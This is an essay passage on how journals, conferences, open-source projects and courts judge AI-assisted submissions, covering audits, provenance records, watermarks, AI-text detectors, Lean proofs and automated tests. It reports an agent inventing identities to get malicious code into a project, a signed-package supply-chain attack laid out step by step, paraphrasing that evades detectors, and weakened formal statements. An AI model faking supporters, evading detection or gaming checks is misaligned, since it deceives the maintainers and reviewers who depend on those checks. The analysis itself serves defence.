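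The contributor replied that his credentials had been compromised and he had not run the agent. It is unclear whether that is true or how much his name helped the agent. Williamson blamed the merge on the stream of arguments, which might have worn the maintainer down no matter who sent them. If the account was stolen, the thief risked no reputation of his own, and the real owner had to explain himself.

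Agents may also try to fake support from other people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that an agent in one of its security tests had invented online identities to get malicious code into a real project, and that a human maintainer rejected the code.

### Flooding a conference to lift a few papers

Someone could exploit a conference's reputation through mass submission, without any trusted author. Shan and colleagues describe how a person might submit many worthless papers so that a conference accepts more of the others. They have not found anyone doing this, but they tested whether software could write and submit a paper without human help, using a single submission that they promptly removed.

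The scheme depends on the conference accepting a fixed share of submissions. If that share is α, *N* people's papers are genuine and *M* are fake, and reviewers reject every fake, then the acceptance rate for genuine papers is

α(1 + *M*/*N*).

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 genuine papers and accepts 25% of submissions. If it also receives 2,000 fakes and rejects them all, it accepts 3,000 genuine papers instead of 2,500, and the acceptance rate for genuine papers rises to 30%. It would previously have rejected the extra 500, so acceptance becomes a weaker sign of quality.

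Shan and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $3 per fake paper, but most of the benefit goes to strangers. An attacker who had ten typical papers in the pool and spent $6,000 on 2,000 fakes would expect three acceptances instead of 2.5. The attack would work better for papers just below the old threshold, if the attacker could tell which ones those were. The attacker could also resubmit rejected fakes to the next conference at almost no further cost. Even so, buying a place on a paper's author list may often be simpler.

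Conferences also might not keep the share of papers they accept fixed. From 2021 to 2025, the standard deviation of acceptance rates was only 0.5 percentage points at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but 3.2 points at AAAI, another large AI conference. Organisers who kept the rate steady in ordinary years might still exclude 2,000 obvious fakes when calculating it. Shan and colleagues object that somebody would first have to identify the fakes, and that attackers would learn to pass a predictable screen, as authors do in Fourie's model.

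One proposal is for conferences to decide in advance how many papers to accept, whatever the number of submissions. This would remove the reason for the attack, since submitting more fakes would no longer create more places. But a conference might have to reject good work in a strong year, and reviewers would still have to read fakes submitted for other reasons.

### Random audits of trusted submitters

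Recipients can trust some submitters and still inspect a random share of their work. Shan and colleagues mention random audits only for suspicious bursts of submissions, but the inspection condition is a reason to audit trusted people too. In the example with errors in 20% of unchecked pieces, inspecting a quarter is enough to meet the condition. If a trusted programmer sends a project 40 changes a year and each takes four hours to review, auditing a quarter of them takes 40 hours a year, compared with 160 for reviewing them all.

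The recipient has to commit to an inspection rate. Suppose an inspection costs the recipient 4 and finding an error saves 200. Inspecting a piece that the submitter didn't check is then worth 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average, so a recipient who decides case by case will inspect only if at least one piece in ten is unchecked. If every submitter checks, inspections find nothing and the recipient stops making them, which leaves submitters no reason to keep checking. The two sides reach a balance only when one piece in ten arrives unchecked. A fixed rate slightly above 25% would do better, as long as the recipient keeps to it through long periods when inspections find nothing.

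Audits that look only for errors become less useful as models improve. When only 2% of unchecked pieces contain an error, even inspecting everything gives the submitter too little reason to check. The recipient could instead find out whether the submitter did the checking. For example, an editor might ask an author to explain one step of the analysis in a short call, or a maintainer might ask what a test showed. If such questions expose an unchecked piece half the time and the loss is still 100, the submitter gains by checking when

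*a* × 0.5 × 100 ≥ 5,

which means an audit rate of 10%. The model's error rate no longer matters. The call has to be live, because a submitter could have a model answer written questions, and some honest people will explain their work badly.

Careful submitters also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a person's work still contains an error after a proper check. If they submit 40 pieces a year and the recipient audits 25% of them, the chance of finding at least one error is nearly 10% a year. A recipient who withdrew all trust after one error would lose many good submitters. It would be fairer to reserve severe penalties for evidence that nobody checked the work, as arXiv does when a paper still contains a chatbot's remarks, and to respond to an ordinary error by inspecting more of that person's work for a while.

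When someone submits work under an institution's name, the recipient can also tell the institution what the audit found. A laboratory or firm may learn something new about its own members this way, and it can then impose the personal penalty that a shared reputation doesn't.

Because the recipient chooses the pieces at random, the audits also measure how good trusted work is. If 100 inspections find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. A recipient who inspects only suspicious work can't make that estimate. But the inspections use time that could have gone to newcomers. And a recipient who sees only four pieces a year from each person will learn much more about trusted submitters as a group than about any one of them.

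Audits would be least effective against someone like Jia Tan, who needed to get only one harmful release past the rest of the project. If a project audits 25% of changes, an attacker has a 75% chance that nobody inspects the harmful one, and may not mind losing an invented identity if somebody does. A project therefore needs to review every change that could give an outsider control of users' machines, however long it has known the contributor.

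## What records of origin can and cannot establish

A recipient would like to know who made a piece of work, and how, before deciding how closely to inspect it. A *provenance record* is a history, often cryptographically signed, of who or what made the work and how it changed afterwards. People expect such records and related tools to establish who submitted the work, whether AI helped to make it, what steps produced it, and whether it is correct.

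| System | Who submitted it | Whether AI helped | What steps produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCID and publishers' identity checks | Yes, with varying certainty | No | No |
| Personhood credentials (proof that an account belongs to one real person) | A person, but not which one | No | No |
| Declarations of AI use | No | If the submitter is honest | Sometimes |
| Watermarks and AI-text detectors | No | Sometimes | No |
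| Content Credentials (signed histories of media files) | Only with an extension | If the software records it | Recorded edits |
| Sigstore and SLSA (signed histories of software builds) | The account or build service | No | The build |

None of these systems directly shows whether the work is correct. A researcher can sign a mistaken analysis with her real name and attach an honest record of every step.

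### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the Content Credentials standard. It had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, though adoption was uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Suppose a researcher photographs some cells for a paper, and the microscope's software supports the standard. The process that C2PA describes would then run as follows:

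1. The software computes a *hash* of the image, a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing one pixel changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct another image with the same one.
2. The software lists its claims about the image, such as the time, the device, any edits and any use of AI, and adds the hash.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only this device or program should hold.
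4. The journal editor's software computes the hash again from the image it received and compares the two. It also uses the matching public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the private key signed this exact list.
5. The editor decides whether to believe the key's owner.

A mathematical check can show whether the image and the list are unchanged. Whether to believe the list again depends on reputation, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification makes the signer's identity the basis of all trust decisions. A valid signature doesn't make a claim more accurate, so if a laboratory gets one claim in ten wrong, one in ten of its signed claims will be wrong. C2PA keeps a list of trusted signers, and C2PA (2025) describes another for the services that certify when somebody signed. An editor who relies on these lists is trusting C2PA's judgement of companies the editor may never have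 heard of.

The record can also have gaps. If somebody crops the image in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded. When another program later signs the file, its signature implicitly covers the crop, although that program has no record of it. When a program combines several images, it checks their records and saves the result, but later readers usually can't repeat the check because they don't have the originals.

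### Lost records and false signatures

A record of origin is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot of the file, saving it in another format or uploading it can remove the record. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large social platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube added a warning, which viewers had to open the description to see, according to the AI Incident Database.

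Some platforms label AI content more reliably than others. For a March 2026 audit, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, so labelling can work when both the generator and the platform support it.

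A missing record counts more heavily against a file when a larger share of genuine files have one. If 20% of genuine images arrived with an intact record and no fakes did, a missing record would lower the odds that an image is genuine by only a fifth. If 95% of genuine images had one, it would lower those odds by a factor of 20. C2PA does not want people to distrust everything without a record, but wider adoption would make that distrust more reasonable. Honest people with older equipment would then face the same disadvantage as authors without a well-known affiliation.

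A camera can also produce a valid signature for an image it should not have signed. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, and the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign such images. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. The revocation did not fully work. Cameras that had not gone online since the update kept signing, and online checking tools kept accepting the images because they didn't check by default whether a certificate was still in force, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*.

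### Signed builds of malicious software

Users of a program usually download a finished package and can't easily tell what source code it came from. *Sigstore* is a free service that lets an automated build system sign a package with a short-lived certificate tied to the system's identity, so developers don't have to guard a permanent key. *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for what a build record should contain and how well the build system must protect it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has built-in records that reach SLSA's Level 2 and let a user confirm that a package came from the official source code, which exposes impostors.

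They didn't expose an attack in May 2026, when malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project appeared on npm with valid signatures. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attackers did it:

1. They proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured script ran their code inside TanStack's own build system before anyone had approved it.
2. Their code planted files in a shared cache, a store of reusable files that the release process later loaded.
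3. During a release, the planted code copied the temporary token that proved the build system's identity, then used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

The records correctly named TanStack's source code and release process, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

SLSA's Level 3 requires a build system to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing identity, which would have blocked this attack. Users would then depend less on each developer and more on whoever runs the build system. Level 3 can't show that the source code is harmless.

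Two checks could have caught the attack without trusting the signature. Both release runs failed, yet packages still appeared, so an alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes. Someone could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source code on a separate system and compared the results. If a build always gives identical output from identical code, any difference means that something has interfered.

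### Asking submitters whether they used AI

Papers and bug reports seldom arrive with a signed record of how they were made, so many recipients ask submitters whether they used AI. Brockmeier recounts that when curl added this question to its vulnerability report form, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use.

Journals have had little more success. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of these policies allowed it if authors declared it. Only 27 journals banned it. He and Bu then estimated AI use from the wording of 5.2 million papers and found that it had grown equally fast at journals with and without a policy.

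They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for declarations of AI writing help, and found 76. The share of papers with a declaration rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it. These figures imply that about 17.2% of all papers, and 16.8% of those with no declaration, used AI, so an editor learns almost nothing from a missing declaration.

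The true rate of disclosure is probably higher than He and Bu found, because they looked in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or on the submission form. Their method also can't distinguish generated text from polished text, and some authors may have thought that polishing didn't need to be disclosed. In *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Bradford quotes a critic who blames rules that exempt "light editing" without defining it. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some rules may have been too new to affect the papers.

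The American Association for Cancer Research found more disclosure in its own submissions, though still not much. It detected probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024, but fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their use of AI, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

Authors have reason to keep quiet about using AI. He and Bu suggest that they fear harsher review or damage to their reputation, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) also notes authors' concern about how a declaration will make their use of AI look. If editors count a declaration against the paper, an author who discloses AI use is worse off than one who used it and said nothing. Editors would get more honest answers by asking what the author checked and how, because a careful author benefits from answering that question.

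### Detecting AI text without the author's help

AI-text detectors look for patterns typical of language models. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT and on AI passages from three leading models. The models wrote half of the AI passages from only a short instruction, and the other half in the style of a particular author after being given five passages by that author.

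| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed, short instruction | AI text missed, imitated style | Imitated scientific text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors therefore catch people who don't try to hide their AI use, but miss about a quarter of scientific passages from people who take one simple precaution. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing. In an older experiment, reported in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues had a second model reword AI text. Rewording cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, an early detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. Today's detectors work differently and may resist rewording better, so the result is stronger evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is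 now.

False alarms are rare, but a recipient of many submissions would still see some. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author supplied five of the passages. If half of arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 contained no AI text, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 120 false accusations that month. The accused would find it hard to defend themselves, since Pangram's founder has called the detector a black box whose verdicts nobody can trace, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A recipient can set a stricter limit on false alarms, but *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that only Pangram still detected AI text well at a limit of 0.5%.

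Even when a detector correctly identifies AI text, an editor cannot tell from the result whether the author thought the argument through, which is what the editor most needs to know. At NeurIPS 2026, 273 of the 969 submissions to the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, got a score of 100% from Pangram, an AI-text detector. According to NeurIPS, Pangram divides a paper into stretches of text and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A score of 100% means it flagged every stretch, which could happen if an author wrote a draft and had a model rewrite it.

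### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI company puts into its model's output. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output detectable by machine, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. Anthropic now marks text from its Claude models worldwide, using a version of a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

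A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words now determine the choice. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can test whether they match it.

In a simplified version, suppose a passage contains 20 choices between two equally likely words. A watermarked passage matches the key in all 20 places, which an unmarked one would do by chance about once in a million times. If someone's rewriting disturbs half the choices, about 15 will still match. But 2% of unmarked passages match in 15 or more places, so the evidence is weak. In a longer passage with 100 choices, about 75 would still match after the same rewriting, and chance would produce that less than once in a million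 times. A watermark in a long text can therefore survive considerable editing, although replacing one word also disturbs the next few choices, which depend on it.

Anthropic gives no measured error rates for its watermark, which it expects to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It also warns that short or factual passages contain few free choices, and code usually fewer still, so a maintainer could learn little from the watermark in a proposed fix. If Claude translates a text that a researcher wrote unaided, the translation is fully marked because Claude chose every word. Masnick (2026) objects that a label which records only that somebody used AI puts people who have their own writing translated, and some disabled writers, in the same category as those who use AI to deceive.

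Most recipients can't yet check for the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits text detection to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and educational institutions. The key works only for Claude, and a submitter can choose another model. In August, OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The same month, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the providers it examined had no public detector and only one company's tool recognised all of the company's own images.

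### Confirming who the submitter is

The usual identifier in science is an ORCID iD, a free 16-digit number that distinguishes researchers with the same name and links them to their papers. Anyone can register, and the owner types in much of the record. Universities and publishers can also add entries, such as a confirmed job or publication, and these are better evidence because the owner can't write them.

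STM, a trade association of academic publishers, recommended in 2025 that journals verify identity more systematically. An author might log in through a university, show an ORCID record with entries added by institutions, or present a passport. Several options are useful because some genuine researchers have no institutional email address. If journals also made every listed author confirm a submission through a verified account, it would be harder to publish under a stranger's name, as somebody did to Spinellis. These checks would not stop paper mill customers, who are real people and want their names on the papers.

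Online projects often care less about a person's name than about whether someone they banned has come back. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, confirm that each applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. They have a different pseudonym on each website, but always the same one when they return to a website. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar system of free but unreplaceable pseudonyms in 2001, to spare honest newcomers the suspicion that arises when anyone can easily get a new name.

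With such a system, a person banned from curl's bug tracker couldn't return under another name. The system would not keep AI out, because people can let an agent use their credential, or sell it to someone who will. But it would limit how many accounts one person could run, which is useful against fake supporters and floods of submissions.

Stronger identity checks can endanger people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick describes a scenario by the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later sends a reporter footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to stay anonymous, but the file's record could identify her, even though she never used AI. The core C2PA standard does not require a creator's identity. An extension, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, lets a named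 person sign a file. An editor would want that signature, but the filmmaker would need to avoid adding it.

Many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, so a passport check would probably deter some of them from reporting real vulnerabilities. Personhood credentials are designed to avoid this, since neither the issuer nor the website should be able to trace a pseudonym to a name. But they would give issuers a great deal of power. If many websites required a credential, anyone the issuer wrongly refused would lose access to all of them.

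### The best case for keeping records

Better records could make submitters more careful even though they don't show whether work is correct. In the earlier example with errors in 20% of unchecked pieces, inspecting a quarter of submissions was just enough to make checking worthwhile for a submitter who stood to lose 100. Someone who can discard the account and lose only 10 gains a tenth as much by checking, so they won't check. An identity that is hard to replace restores the larger loss. It also makes a track record or a place on a list like Vouch's more reliable, provided the same person still controls the account.

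A build record can also make an attack harder to hide. The release of xz that contained Jia Tan's backdoor included a script that was missing from the public source code. If users had accepted only packages that a separate, secure system had built from the public code, the attacker would have had to put the script in that code, where other developers could have read it. They might still have missed it.

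Records of origin may help most by making work easier to check. Lovén proposes that every AI-assisted paper come with a machine-readable record of the model version, data, prompts and human decisions, with a log connecting them. A reviewer who doubted a number could trace it back to the calculation and the data, and would notice if a real value had been attached to the wrong thing. With even a simple record, the K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* might have known that the outline came from AI.

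Ma points out that an author needs to set out the structure of an argument only once, while every reader who checks a conventional paper has to reconstruct it. If the record takes the author three hours to prepare and saves three reviewers an hour each and ten later readers half an hour each, the net saving is 3 + 5 − 3 = 5 hours. If nobody checks the paper, the author's three hours are wasted.

Submitters can invent logs too. The false HTTP/3 report that curl received in 2025 included made-up debugger output. A log is harder to invent if an independent service runs the test and signs the result, but curl's maintainers can usually run a small test themselves, which is better. Signed logs are more useful when repeating the work would take weeks of computing or require patient data that reviewers aren't allowed to see. The recipient then has to rely on somebody's account of what happened, and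 an independent service has less reason than the submitter to make the work look good.

Somebody would have to store these records, verify the signatures and settle disputes. Lovén names arXiv and OpenReview as candidates but says neither has the resources. Recipients would also have to open some of the records. Lovén cites a check of one journal issue in which articles carried a badge for sharing data. Only one in fourteen could be fully reproduced from what the authors had shared.

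## Checks that do not depend on who submitted the work

A maintainer who can run a test herself doesn't need a signed log of it or the name of the person who sent the code. Reputation matters little when a submitter supplies something that is easy to check and hard to fake. In the earlier bug-report example, 40% of reports from known reporters were valid, compared with 5% from unknown reporters. Suppose the maintainers find a test that 90% of valid reports pass but only 0.1% of invalid ones do. Passing it multiplies the odds that a report is valid by 900, which raises the probability to 99.8% for a known reporter and 97.9% for an unknown one. The gap between them shrinks from 35 percentage points to about 2.

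A report that fails the test is still more likely to be valid if it comes from a known reporter (6.3%) than from a stranger (0.5%). Every such check also requires some judgement.

| What the submitter supplies | What a recipient can check cheaply | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement matches the paper, and whether the result matters |
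| A legal citation | Whether the case exists | Whether it supports the point and is still good law |
| A working demonstration of a vulnerability | Whether the software misbehaves as described | Whether an attacker could gain anything |
| Code that passes automated tests | Whether it builds and the existing tests still pass | Whether the project wants it, and what the tests miss |

### A famous name on 722 manuscripts

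On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts got attention at once because they came from OpenAI, whereas few mathematicians would have opened 722 manuscripts from a stranger.

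Readers couldn't use OpenAI's name to judge which of its 722 manuscripts were right, because it was on all of them. A day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

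About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did, as the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This is weak evidence for the code because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake, which had a 55% chance of turning up among the papers without code even if the code made no difference. The better reason to trust the code is that a computer can check the proofs written in it.

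### What Lean guarantees

A Lean user writes the theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof in which every step must follow from fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for everyday use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can now check their own papers in Lean. An unknown author can therefore offer the same evidence as OpenAI.

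The submitter does most of the work, though the recipient may need a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can have bugs too. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), it accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, in July 2026, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as con-leche's creator, Breitner, recalls in *Riemann con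 leche* (2026).

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and comparator runs the submitted code in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can check the proof with more than one program. This removes the need to trust the submitter, but the person writing the statement must still get it right.

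### Why a person must still read the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that, for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct but applies to all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but would reject any attempt to prove it.

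A mistake that makes the statement *easier* is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the rule that √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 for any *a* and *b* that are zero or more. If an AI adds the condition that both numbers are at least 1, Lean will accept a valid proof that leaves out every case with a smaller number. Lean's conventions, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, can also mislead readers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 faults that a computer could confirm, such as false theorems and conditions that nothing can satisfy, in versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems. Some versions overlap, so the count doesn't give an error rate.

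Of the 290 theorems for which OpenAI released Lean code, Xena found about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and described the release as including formal versions of many of the proofs. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers its main theorem. In mid-November, Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but nobody had yet compared all the statements systematically.

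The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that it exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many. Readers have to rely on the written argument for that conclusion.

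The amount a person has to read varies widely. For Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects everything needed to understand the statement in 170 lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. At a minute a line, the first would take under three hours to read and the second about 93. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Both counts leave out Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose definitions human experts have reviewed. Readers who rely on Mathlib no longer have to trust the reputation of the proof's author, but they are trusting the reputation of those experts.

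AI can help compare a formal statement with the paper. In tests that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol approved no bad statements, but only 52.4% of the good ones. A model this cautious could clear about half of the good statements and leave the rest to people. Mickus and Petkevičius themselves audited a project on faster multiplication and found that two of the five goals marked "Proved" covered only special cases.

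*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers a critic who objected to an always-true condition in the Riemann proof. Such a condition adds nothing, but it can't make a valid proof invalid. Readers can check this without understanding the rest of the proof.

A correct formal proof doesn't show that the paper's argument works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match its written proof. Readers can rely on the formal version if they only want to use the theorem, but they still have to check the paper if they want to learn the method. Lean also can't settle disputes about academic conduct, such as the accusations in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*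 (2026).

### Real cases that don't support the argument

Courts have a simpler check in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project that finds a case from its citation. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million. This check would have exposed the nonexistent decisions in *Lacey* within seconds, whichever firm had signed the brief.

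Confirming that a cited case exists doesn't show whether it supports the point, so somebody has to read the decision. A tool called a citator shows whether a later court has overturned it, but the established ones require a paid subscription. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a needless concession.

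Charlotin's count of court cases with AI errors has been falling, and he suspects that subtler mistakes are replacing some of the invented citations. The evidence for this is thin. Harvey's tests show that good models make subtle mistakes, but not that they make more of them than before. Nobody seems to have counted both kinds of error over time in a random sample of filings. Measuring the share of errors that are subtle would mislead, because that share can rise even when the number of subtle errors doesn't. If invented cases fell from 60 to 10 while misdescribed ones stayed at 40, the misdescribed share would double from 40% to 80%.

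Even if a lawyer removes invented citations without replacing them, judges lose a useful warning. Suppose a lawyer files an unchecked AI draft with 20 citations, each with a 5% chance of being invented. A judge who looks them all up has a 64% chance of finding at least one that doesn't exist, which would be a good reason to read the other cases closely. Running the draft through a citation checker first removes that warning but leaves the misdescribed cases, which are harder to spot. In the English case involving the nonexistent *R v J*, the boy's lawyers could challenge the prosecutor's substitute only by reading it.

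### Running the exploit and the tests

In its 2026 bounty rules, GitHub asks for a working demonstration of a vulnerability, which can be checked without knowing who submitted it. Suppose a project gets 100 reports and each takes four hours to assess. If running a demonstration takes ten minutes and 25 of them work, the maintainers need about 17 hours to run them all and 100 hours to assess those 25. That is about 117 hours instead of 400, a saving of more than two-thirds.

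A demonstration shows that the software does something, but a maintainer must still decide whether that matters. The behaviour might already be documented, as with three of Mythos's findings in curl. The demonstration might also depend on settings that nobody uses, or on access that would let an attacker do worse things anyway. And some real flaws are hard to trigger on demand, for example those that depend on exact timing, so a maintainer who always requires a demonstration will reject a few of them.

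The rule also saves little work if a person has to find out that the evidence is fake, as Stenberg did with the false HTTP/3 report of 2025. Google's demand for stronger proof didn't stop the invalid reports either. Projects would gain more if a machine ran each demonstration on a clean copy of the software before a maintainer saw the report.

The curl project already checks code in much this way. A proposed change goes through the same roughly 200 automated jobs whether it comes from a newcomer or from Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder. The jobs run before a person reviews the change, so a maintainer doesn't have to spend time on one that fails to build or breaks an existing feature.

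Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because tests try particular inputs while a proof covers every case in its statement. An AI can write code that passes every test but mishandles an untested input, and a backdoor like the one in xz needn't break any test. The maintainers also have to decide whether they want the feature, and check whether anyone will look after it and whether the author has changed a test to make it pass.

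Automatic checks carry their own risk because they run a stranger's code before anyone has read it. The attackers who published malicious TanStack packages got in this way. A project therefore has to run outsiders' code in isolation, without access to its passwords or release process.

### How good are AI reviewers?

Most scientific papers contain no formal proof and can't be run like a program. For these papers, an AI reviewer is the nearest thing to an easy check. It can review a paper without knowing who wrote it if the journal removes the names first, which journals should do because the models favor famous authors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested how good such reviews are. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists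 judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised.

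The comparison somewhat favours the models. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made 8.8 on average and may have included minor suggestions that lowered their score. All 82 papers had also been published, so the study doesn't show how well AI reviewers spot the many weak or invented papers that journals receive. On the other hand, newer models have since come out.

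The more lasting problem may be that AI reviewers are too similar. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a particular flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 12.5% of the time, but three that always agreed would miss it 50% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers didn't share, including poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and exaggerating small problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones, not replace them.

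### Hullman's case against checkable proxies

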